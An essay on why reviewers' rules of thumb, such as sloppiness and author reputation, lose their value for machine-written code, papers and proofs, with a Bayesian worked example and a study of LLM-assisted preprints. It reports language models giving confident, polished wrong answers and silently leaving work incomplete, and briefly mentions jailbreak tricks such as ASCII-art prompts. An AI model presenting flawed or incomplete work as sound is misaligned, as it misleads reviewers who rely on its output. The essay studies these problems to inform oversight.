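# Reviewers' Rules of Thumb and Machine-Generated Work: Why Cues Learned from Human Errors Fail, and Whether Reviewers Can Be Retrained

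## What reviewers look for in human work

A reviewer decides whether someone else's work goes ahead, such as whether a change enters a program, a paper enters a journal, or an argument counts as a proof. Reviewers usually have far less time than the author had, so experienced ones choose which parts to read closely. They choose partly from things they can see at a glance, such as messy formatting, a missing reference or an unknown name on the title page. They learned these habits on work by people. Language models, AI systems trained on text, now write prose, code and proofs on request, and in software they submit whole changes for review, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes. How far the old habits still help with such work depends on what they were and why they worked.

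### Three kinds of review

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to shared software, often as a "pull request", and one or more colleagues read it, comment, and either approve it or ask for more work. Michael Fagan set out a formal procedure in 1976 in which a group met and went through the code line by line, but the meetings took so much time that most teams never adopted them. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe the informal, routine process that replaced them, in which the reviewer opens the changed files in a review tool and types comments next to the code.

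Reviewers don't read every part of a change with equal care. Three eye-tracking studies summarized in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) suggest that they first scan every changed line and then focus on certain parts. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues observed ten experienced reviewers, most of them recommended as especially good, carrying out 25 real reviews. The changes ranged from 2 lines to 34,520, the largest because it included a big auto-generated file. The reviewers sometimes understood the whole change. At other times they looked only at the aspects they knew about, stopped partway, or reached a shallow understanding and relied on passing tests and the other reviewers. One who had read only part of a change explained that it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". They spent little effort on boilerplate,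 documentation and code that followed an established pattern, and concentrated on complicated logic and parallel processing. The sample is small, but it favoured good reviewers, so ordinary review is unlikely to be more thorough.

Peer review is the equivalent for research. A journal or conference sends a submitted paper to other researchers, called referees, who judge whether the work is sound and whether it matters. In an experimental field, a referee would have to repeat the experiments to check everything. Instead, the referee takes a lot on trust and typically spends two to six hours on a paper.

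Referees of mathematics papers can in principle check the work fully, because the whole argument is on the page. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) conducted 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors. Interviewees said refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one called 50 hours "not unusual", and most journals use only one referee. Published proofs deliberately omit routine steps because they would otherwise be too long to follow, and filling in a single "it is easy to see that" may take an afternoon. Referees therefore look for the main structure of the argument and then for the places where it could fail. One interviewee starts a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier thought about the problem that the difficulty has to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper with great care, found it excellent,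 and admitted, "I simply believed the second part because it was very plausible."

That second part may have been correct. If it was not, the reviewer approved work that was wrong, which is called a false acceptance. Greiffenhagen's editors accept that this happens. They think publication makes a result more likely to be correct but does not certify it, and they hold the author primarily responsible for mistakes. One editor considered the author 100% responsible and the referee 85%.

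### The cues

A cue is a feature that a reviewer can see quickly and uses as a sign of whether the work is correct. Many cues are sloppiness signals, which are features that look like carelessness, such as typos, notation that changes halfway through, and badly laid-out code. Another kind of cue is provenance, meaning who or what produced the work, which the reviewer can know before reading it. Some cues are visible only to a specialist, such as a theorem that looks too strong for the method used to prove it.

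Programmers call some of their cues "code smells". A code smell is a symptom of a possible problem in code or its design, such as an overlong function or a passage copied into several places, and it need not be a bug. Han, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review*, checked 25,415 review comments from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt open-source communities by hand and found 1,539 reviews that dealt with smells. The smells usually arose because the author had broken the project's coding conventions. Some of the Microsoft programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed began every review by checking conventions of this kind, such as formatting and the names of functions and variables.

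Reviewers sometimes did little after that first pass. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by topic. Improvements such as readability and the removal of unused code made up 29%. Defects made up only 14%, and most were small logic errors, although programmers and managers both named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Interviewees complained about colleagues who commented on formatting because it was easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers do this and miss security problems in the same code. Reviewers are supposed to use cues to decide where to look more closely, but in these reviews they had commented on the cues instead of looking further.

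Reviewers of papers have similar lists, mostly unwritten. In a Hacker News thread that ColinWright (2012) started, a commenter who reviewed articles for the engineering society IEEE listed bad English (sentences too broken to parse, not the odd typo), missing references to important work, and too many references to the author's own work. The commenter reasoned that "sloppiness in language correlates with sloppiness in research". In mathematics, one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described noticing that the write-up had suddenly become "a little lackadaisical" and that the level of detail had changed. From that point on, the interviewee would want every word checked.

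### Aaronson's ten signs

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed his warning signs in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. In January 2008 people were asking him about a preprint that claimed a fast method for the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He had not read it, and said that it somehow did not cross his threshold of plausibility. The preprint turned out to contain a flaw, and its author withdrew the claim. Aaronson then asked how anyone can decide "in ten minutes or less" whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading.

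His first sign is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system in which nearly all mathematicians write. He estimated, not entirely seriously, that checking for this alone would catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. He gave no reason, but the likely one is that people who never learned the profession's ordinary tools have probably missed much else. Another sign is a change of tone, from claiming a proof in the abstract to writing in the conclusion that the method "seems to work".

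Other signs concern the mathematics. The approach may prove too much. For example, if an argument that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time would also show this for 2SAT, a similar problem that computers solve quickly, the reader knows the argument is wrong without finding the error. Or the paper may contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a result, and later saved some time by rejecting papers that contradicted it without reading them. The last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares this to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then told you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown. He calls this test the slipperiest of the ten and in many cases the decisive one.

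Anyone can apply the TeX test, but the Beijing test takes years of experience in the field, and even experienced readers disagree about its results. A commenter under the post objected that the celebrated and correct proof that computers can quickly test whether a number is prime would have failed three of the ten signs, including the Beijing test. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea, built on serious number theory, when he first read the paper.

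*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) pointed readers to Aaronson's ten signs as an initial screen, after a claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, failed that year. Aaronson had offered them only for that purpose, and wrote that a paper may fail some of the tests and still be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

### Why the cues worked

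If missing captions and wrong calculations go together, it is because they share a cause in the author, since a missing caption does not make a calculation wrong. Someone who does not understand a problem will tend to make mistakes of substance, and also to choose misleading names, overlook the relevant literature and be vague about the hard step. Someone who is tired or rushing to meet a deadline leaves out both minus signs and captions. A missing caption is easier to spot than a missing minus sign, so it gives a reviewer some reason to check the calculation for errors.

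Michael J. I. Brown of Monash University treats sloppy presentation as a warning sign because careful science takes months or years, and a person who has put in that time can surely spare a little more to proofread the manuscript and draw decent figures. His example is a paper by Ermanno Borra and Eric Trottier, who claimed to have detected signals "probably from extraterrestrial intelligence". Brown was first made suspicious by blurry graphs and by captions on a different page from their figures. He then found stronger reasons for doubt, including the paper's reliance on Fourier analysis, a mathematical technique notorious for producing artefacts. This is a single case, though, and Brown chose it because the cue had worked.

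In *Exploring the Influence of Identifier Names on Code Quality*, Butler, Wermelinger and colleagues (2010) started from the idea that a bad name in code may show that the programmer did not understand the problem or the solution. They took about 65,000 methods (small named units of code) from eight open-source Java projects and checked the names in them against style guidelines, looking for names that were too short, too long, oddly capitalized or made of non-words. They then compared the results with automatic measures of quality, including the warnings of a bug-finding tool, and found that flawed names went with lower-quality code. They also treated each naming flaw like a medical test and asked how well it picks out the problem cases, which is how any cue should be judged.

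The weakness of their study is its measure of quality, since tool warnings and complexity scores are not confirmed bugs, and the tool raises false alarms. Butler and colleagues also cite work by Boogerd and Moonen on two commercial C programs, where fixing bugs sometimes introduced new violations of the coding rules, so that by some of those rules the repaired code looked worse than the broken code. The study of names did not test the effects of tiredness and haste, so that part of the explanation still rests on common sense.

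### Who wrote it

Knowing who wrote a piece of work also influences reviewers. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested mathematicians' common claim that a proof stands apart from its author. They showed 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates three short arguments online and asked them to rate how persuasive each was from 0 to 100. A random half of each argument's readers learned who had written it. Naming Timothy Gowers as the author of an informal argument about the digits of π raised its rating by about 8 points. An argument from a picture, by J. E. Littlewood, gained 17 points among the researchers when he was named. The rating of an ordinary formal proof from a textbook did not rise when its author was named.

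A textbook may carry less weight than a famous name, so in a second experiment the researchers used a harder formal proof by George Pólya with 71 mathematicians in the United States. Again the name made no difference. A third experiment, with 214 mathematicians and more tightly worded instructions, reproduced the original pattern. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that a famous name affects only the doubt that remains after reading.

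That offers limited reassurance, because their formal proofs were short enough to leave little doubt, whereas a referee with a 50-page paper has plenty. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos partly acknowledge this, suggesting that a name might affect how readers judge an extremely complex proof. The experiments also didn't include wrong arguments under famous names, so they measure how much a name sways readers but not how often it leads them to accept an error.

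Smaller interview studies had similar findings. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, list relying on other mathematicians who have already read a proof as one of three general reading strategies, along with reading line by line and reading in blocks. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, gave nine mathematicians proofs with some steps missing and said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Most accepted the proofs, and one admitted to assuming that the text would be "correct and good". The mathematicians became more critical when they were told afterwards that a student had written the same text. Some of the extra criticism may come from reading the text a second time, since the colleague's version always came first. Mathematicians also expect a student to spell out more.

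Presentation alone can also persuade. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos report that mathematicians found an argument from a picture significantly more convincing when text described the picture. Similarly, developers often fall back on familiar patterns when they assess unfamiliar code, according to an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study that *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites.

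### Misses and unfair hits

Good form has never guaranteed good substance, even in work by experts. Aaronson knows all ten signs, yet in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* he recalls having to admit to four substantive mathematical errors in his published papers, which his students and colleagues found later. None of the errors invalidated a paper's main message.

Good work can also fail these checks. Aaronson names David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two founders of quantum computing, as people who wrote up real breakthroughs without TeX, and a commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. A reviewer's bad first impression is more likely to hurt a recent PhD than someone of that standing. "New authors are young, you don't trust them yet," one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said, and others said that papers by established names need less stringent checking because the system would otherwise collapse.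 Aaronson kept authors' names off his list because of the "danger of elitism", though he granted that names play a role in what he reads.

Reviewers who treat broken grammar as a sign of carelessness are more likely to misjudge authors who write in a second language. A native speaker's errors may well come from haste, but those of someone who learned English as an adult mostly reflect when and how they learned it. *The Psychology of Peer Review*, an essay on refereeing in mathematics, urges referees to read charitably and says this matters most for international and early-career authors. The American Mathematical Society cited implicit bias as a reason when it began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals in 2022, but referees can still see the grammar.

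## Why a reliable cue can stop working

A reviewer who trusts polished work more than messy work is assuming that correct work is polished more often than wrong work. How far the assumption holds can be written as a likelihood ratio:

P(polished given correct) / P(polished given wrong)

Cue validity is how well a cue separates correct from incorrect work in a given body of work. For polish, we can measure it as the ratio of how common polish is in correct work to how common it is in incorrect work. A ratio well above 1 makes polish a useful sign of correctness. At a ratio of 1, polish is equally common in both, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

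The reviewer also needs the base rate, the share of all submitted work that is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a polished piece is correct are the base rate, expressed as odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

In an invented example, people submit 1,000 pieces of work, of which 700 are correct. They polish 80% of the correct pieces and 30% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of polish for correct work is about 2.7. Of the 650 polished pieces, 560 are correct, or 86%. A reviewer who rejects everything unpolished catches 210 of the 300 wrong pieces, or 70%, but also rejects 140 correct ones.

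A machine then submits 1,000 pieces, of which 70% are again correct. Of the correct pieces, 98% are polished, as are 95% of the wrong ones, so the ratio drops to 1.03. A polished piece is correct 71% of the time, barely better than the 70% for all pieces. Rejecting unpolished work catches 15 of the 300 wrong pieces. Finally, suppose the machine improves until 95% of its work is correct, while the polish rates for correct and wrong pieces stay the same.

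| | Human work, 70% correct | Machine work, 70% correct | Machine work, 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.7 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Chance that a polished piece is correct | 86% | 71% | 95% |
| Share of wrong pieces that the screen catches | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong pieces accepted, per 1,000 submitted | 90 | 285 | about 48 |

Checking the improved machine's work for polish does almost nothing, because approving every piece unseen would be right 95% of the time anyway. But a reviewer who approves all its polished work makes about half as many false acceptances as with human work, and could easily conclude that the check still works. A study that measures how reliable a source is doesn't show how well a cue separates its good work from its bad, or vice versa.

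Sloppiness is still a bad sign when it appears. The 70% machine produces few unpolished pieces, but slightly more than half of them are wrong (15 of 29).

Nobody knows the true percentages for real code or real papers, but there are four reasons to expect the ratio to move towards 1 when a language model does the work.

### Polish no longer costs effort

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of signalling in 1973. An action can tell an observer something about a person if it requires a sacrifice that only some people find worthwhile. The sacrifice also has to be smaller for the people the observer is looking for. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies this account to written messages, where the sacrifice may be time, effort or reputation. For example, a mathematician who has used TeX for years can easily typeset a new paper in it. An amateur once had to learn TeX first, but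 a language model can now produce it for either of them.

The best evidence that this matters comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. In April 2023 the platform introduced an AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. After language models became widely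 used, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion, and employers would pay much less for it.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market without written proposals, in which employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation uses data from before language models, so it measures how much employers had relied on the proposals, not what has happened since.

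An employer has to guess how a candidate will perform later, whereas a reviewer can check the finished work. That should help reviewers, but they used cues because they didn't have time to check everything, and they still don't have that time when a cue stops working.

### Form and substance no longer share a cause

A confused or hurried human author tends to get both the notation and the argument wrong. Language models can break this link even when a person does the research, because the author may have a model write it up, so that the presentation comes from the model and the substance from the author. When a model does all the work, its spelling does not get worse when the problem is too hard for it. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) provides a small example. It tested people and models on made-up words, and some people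 typed "macumber" for "mucumbers" or added a stray "yes", while the models made no slips of this kind.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, examined how the form of machine-written answers changed when their substance got worse. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that was typically 37 words long. The passage cut the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points. When the prompt requested an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%, but the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 86% to 85%. The models gave explanations as often as before, and on average they rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

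Another language model did the grading, though a second grading model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The study also had no human comparison group, and students can write orderly explanations of wrong answers too. Still, the result is a problem for reviewers, because a coherent argument is a much better cue than tidy formatting, and here the arguments stayed coherent while the substance got worse.

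In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) describes the same break from the programmer's side. He argues that programmers used to have to understand unfamiliar code before making a non-trivial change to it, because otherwise they would most likely get nowhere. This limited who could contribute, and a reviewer who received a working change could assume that at least one person had understood the code. When a model writes a change that passes the automatic tests, that limit is gone. The person who asked for the change doesn't have to understand it, and nothing shows reviewers whether they have understood it themselves.

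Reviewers must then judge their own understanding, which people do badly. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students greatly overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He suspects the same applies to algorithms and software designs, and that junior programmers are most at risk because they lack the skill to notice what they have missed. He also points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less for themselves.

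These are inferences from psychology, and Spinellis offers no measurements of code reviewers. The old control was also imperfect, since programmers have long copied code they only half understood. But it did not rely on people to judge how well they understood the code. Automatic tests replace only part of that control, because they check only what the code does in the cases someone thought to test.

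### Visible faults disappear first

Machine-written work often passes through several filters before a reviewer sees it. Developers train models on ratings from people, who mark down answers that look wrong. Coding agents test their own programs and fix what fails. The faults that these raters and tests catch are often ones that a reviewer would have noticed too.

In another invented example, 50 of 100 faulty programs have a fault that a reviewer would notice at a glance, and the other 50 have a hidden one. Training and tests eliminate 45 of the visible cases and 5 of the hidden ones. This halves the number of faulty programs, but a reviewer who could have caught half of the original 100 at a glance can now catch only 5 of the remaining 50 that way. Most of those 50 have surface plausibility, a polished and idiomatic look that work can have whether or not it is correct.

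Something similar happened with earlier language models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted answers from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, wrong and avoidant (refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question). Early models often produced avoidant answers. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often where early models would have given none. People checking the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions. Training had replaced an obvious failure, the missing answer, with a less obvious one. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so the rates will have changed.

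*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that later stages of training reduce certain errors that models pick up from their data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Many readers would recognize these errors. One experiment tested more directly how training models for human approval affects the people judging the answers.

Reviewers are especially likely to overlook omissions, because missing work leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) compares several models, all of which tended to leave content incomplete. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes the same tendency in larger jobs, where an AI system may produce sophisticated software but leave out a key part of what the user asked for.

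### Errors where reviewers don't expect them

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the best-known case that machine errors differ in kind from human ones. They start with the ways people guard against each other's mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical staff count the instruments after an operation. These safeguards work because human errors are fairly predictable. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know, their mistakes cluster, and they make more of them when tired or distracted. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing the answer.

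By this account, language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, and the mistakes don't cluster around particular topics. A model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to output the claim that cabbages eat goats. It may correctly describe what makes a product profitable, then get wrong what money is. Its answers sound equally confident whether they are right or absurdly wrong.

They also list ways in which the errors are less strange than they look:

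- Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but the wording of an opinion poll changes people's answers too.
- Models favour familiar answers, such as "America" when the question is about somewhere more exotic, much as people reach for whatever comes to mind first.
- Some models lose track of the middle of a long document and remember the beginning and end better.
- Researchers have tested whether models perform better when offered money or threatened with death.
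- Some tricks for getting past a model's restrictions would also work on people, such as claiming that a request is a joke. Others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters.

Schneier and Sanders suggest training models so that their mistakes are more like human ones, and building new safeguards for the mistakes that are not. One safeguard is to ask a model the same question many times in different words, which a person would not put up with, and combine the answers.

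Their claim that errors are spread evenly is too strong. Four months earlier, Zhou and colleagues had found that nearly every model they tested made more errors on questions people find harder, in areas from addition to geography and science. Later studies of AI agents show a similar pattern. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for the agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 software tasks from the evaluation group METR. They found that, overall, the time a human professional needs for a task was a good guide to how hard it was for the AI systems.

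However, reviewers need to know whether they can safely skim the easy parts, and on this question the evidence better supports Schneier and Sanders. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty so low that the models could be trusted completely. Of the OSWorld tasks that are easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rose as the time a task takes people increased from 2 to 30 minutes. A reviewer who expects many more errors in a half-hour task than in a five-minute one will therefore be wrong.

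The kind of task also matters. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five types. Within each type, puzzles that were harder for people were generally harder for the models (correlations of 0.59 to 0.72), but across all the puzzles the correlation was negative (−0.51 to −0.32). Arithmetic puzzles were hardest for people and easiest for every model, while mazes were hardest for the models. The models agreed closely with one another. The study measured difficulty by people's response times and by the amount of text the models generated while reasoning, so it does not directly show where errors occur. It suggests, however, that experience with people would lead a reviewer to look for errors in the wrong type of problem.

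Models also give the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when they are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Asking one model repeatedly, as Schneier and Sanders propose, has a similar weakness. In Akimitsu's tests, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers varied. However, those tests repeated each question in identical wording, so they don't test the full proposal.

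The evidence on clustering is more favourable to Schneier and Sanders. If a model lacked a piece of knowledge, its answers to the questions that depend on it should be right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups and found none when one model's answers were drawn independently. Finding one error would then give a reviewer little help in locating the next.

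*Cognitive Dark Matter* revisits Toby Ord's analysis of long tasks, in which an AI system has the same chance p of getting each step right and so completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time, and the error is equally likely to be at any step. AI systems' results on coding tasks are consistent with this analysis but don't prove that every step is equally risky. A referee who goes straight to the hardest step, as one of Greiffenhagen's did, expects errors to be concentrated there. If Ord's analysis is even roughly right, a machine-written proof could as easily fail in the routine pages before it. Terence Tao has also remarked that the mistakes in AI-written proofs can be very unlike human errors.

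Models' errors resemble people's only in part. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in a problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. But *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models' errors resemble people's only when the models are neither too weak nor too strong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that people had missed in all three judgments. As models improve, a reviewer's sense of what is hard may become less useful for predicting the models' errors.

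Reviewers could also once take warning from an author's loss of confidence partway through a paper, which is one of Aaronson's ten signs. Models give less of this warning if they answer questions that earlier models left unanswered, and if they rate problems as easier when they are more likely to get them wrong. Neither finding shows how often current models express doubt in a long proof or a code change.

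### How large the effects are

There are theoretical reasons to expect the likelihood ratio to fall, but they don't establish how far it will fall, or that it will fall at all. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model people who write to convince an evaluator of their expertise. The evaluator learns less if AI helps the weaker writers most, because everyone's text then looks alike, but learns more if AI helps the experts much more, because the gap then widens.

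They tested this in 2023 with 343 people. Each person wrote job or business pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Evaluators with experience in the field, who knew whether ChatGPT had been involved, judged whether each writer was an expert. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average, a real loss but a much smaller one than in the invented example above. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, the evaluators became more accurate. Poor English had been hiding expertise, and ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts.

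Polish could in principle become a bad sign. Fourie argues in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that when fluent prose is easy to produce, the relation between prose and quality weakens towards zero, and that it would reverse only if AI use were concentrated among authors with weaker evidence. In the invented example, suppose that only people whose work was wrong used the machine. Then 80% of correct work and 95% of wrong work would be polished, a ratio of 0.84. Fourie does not claim that this has happened, and notes that nobody has tested how quickly readers adjust.

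Reviewers might also find new cues. Evaluators in the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues wanted costlier evidence, such as background checks, about 6–9% more when ChatGPT had been available. Cui, Dias and Ye studied a freelancing platform where an AI tool helped write 17% of all cover letters. They estimated that the link between a letter's quality and callbacks fell by half and that employers gave more weight to work histories, according to *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026). Recruiters in *Labor market signals* (2026) valued good human-written letters more once they learned that applicants were using language models, but that cue works only if recruiters can tell which letters are human-written.

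The economic models differ on how well such substitutes would work because they make different assumptions. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, employers can still identify every worker's ability when workers can only buy AI output. If workers can also sell their own output and AI is abundant, their submissions no longer depend on their effort. The model in Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) includes evidence that is hard for AI to imitate, such as a supervised work trial. More such evidence usually helps evaluators, but it can also leave them knowing less, because the AI provider may respond by selling to weaker candidates instead of stronger ones.

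To be useful, a new cue for code or proofs would have to be more common in correct machine work than in wrong work, and only counting how often it appears in actual submissions can establish that. The count would need repeating, because developers can train models to satisfy a new cue just as they trained them to produce clean formatting.

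## Polished prose as a sign of good research

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether complex, professional-sounding prose still goes with good research when a language model can write it. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

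### How the study worked

Repositories don't record who used a language model, so the researchers inferred it from abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They could then use the words in any later abstract to estimate α, the share of its sentences that a model had written or altered. They counted a preprint as assisted if α was above 0.1.

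For writing complexity they reversed the Flesch Reading Ease score, an old readability formula:

complexity = 1.015 × (words / sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 206.835

Longer sentences and longer words both raise the complexity score. To gain 20 points, an author would have to add a syllable to about every fourth word, or 20 words to every sentence. Complexity in this sense is not quite the same as polish, and many editors would call it bad writing.

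The study used publication as its measure of quality, checking which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Assisted abstracts were more complex in all three repositories. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they were unassisted, but less likely if they were assisted. The table shows the change in the odds of publication associated with 20 extra points of complexity, calculated from the regression coefficients in the study's supplement. The figures are approximate because the supplement rounds the coefficients to three decimals.

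| | Unassisted | Assisted | Unassisted, adjusted for month and field | Assisted, adjusted for month and field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

These effects are small. If a preprint has a 40% chance of publication, a 4% fall in the odds reduces that to 39%. Adjusting for month matters because assisted papers were more common late in the period, and a paper posted in May 2024 had only a few weeks to get through peer review. On arXiv, adjusting for month and field removes about two thirds of the difference between assisted and unassisted papers. The difference stays statistically significant in every repository, but the adjusted slopes for assisted papers are close to flat, so it is safer to conclude that complexity stopped being a good sign than that it became a bad one.

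The difference between the two may not matter to reviewers in practice, since they rarely know which papers are LLM-assisted. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, who led the study, put the share of assisted papers at around 30% by 2024. With that mix, the opposite slopes for assisted and unassisted papers would largely cancel out.

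Kusumegi and colleagues checked their result against referee reports from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that publishes reports on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The 28,000 reports covered 7,243 submissions, with ratings from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept), and using them avoided the problem of the short window. The same faint pattern appeared. A 20-point difference in complexity was associated with a rating about 0.1 higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 lower for assisted ones.

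### Seeing through the prose, or disliking it

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but both of their measures of quality are reviewers' verdicts. If the prose had disguised a weak paper, reviewers would have accepted it and the paper would have counted as good, so these data cannot reveal false acceptances. Reviewers did reject ornate assisted papers somewhat more often than plain ones, and the prose did not deceive the reviewers who rejected them.

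Reviewers may have rejected the papers because the research was weak or because they recognized the style and disliked it. Some details in the supplement fit the second explanation well. The reversal comes mainly from vocabulary and is much weaker for sentence length. It also appears for promotional words and for clauses built on an "-ing" verb, which were about twice as common in assisted arXiv abstracts as in unassisted ones. Language models overuse these features, so a reader trying to spot machine writing would look for them. But reviewers don't seem to have penalized assistance itself. The ICLR coefficients imply that an assisted paper with a fairly readable abstract (a Flesch score above about 30) was rated at least as highly as an unassisted one.

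Another possible explanation is that assisted authors relied on the model to different degrees. The group includes both authors who had a model tidy two sentences and authors who had it write the whole abstract. Those who relied on it most may have produced the most ornate prose and also taken less care over the research. Reviewers could then be judging the substance correctly without paying any attention to the prose.

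The detector is also a problem because it uses the same words as the complexity score, so it is more likely to flag an author who writes ornately without a machine's help. The method comes from Liang (2025), who reports errors below 3.5% when estimating the share of machine-altered text across a whole body of papers, which is much easier than classifying one abstract. For single arXiv papers, the estimates by Kusumegi and colleagues correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. Their correlations with another detector, which uses a range of language features, were only 0.15 to 0.30 across the three repositories.

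Authors also chose whether to use a model, and those who did may differ in other ways. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The shift was stronger among authors working in non-native English contexts. If journals accept fewer papers from these authors for unrelated reasons, that could explain some of the reversal. The adjusted figures control for month and field but not for the author's country. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that detection was imperfect and that authors chose whether to use a model, and say that reading the results as causal requires assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

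### Later evidence

The preprints also predate reasoning models, and the researchers say that better models could amplify, alter or even reverse the effects. The closest to a replication with newer models comes from one management journal, *Organization Science*, whose editors set up a task force on AI. *More Versus Better* (2026) reports that submissions have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT while writing quality has fallen, and that AI-generated text accounts for nearly all of both changes. The sample included 6,957 submissions, and those with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* adds that editors rejected most of the AI-written papers without sending them to referees.

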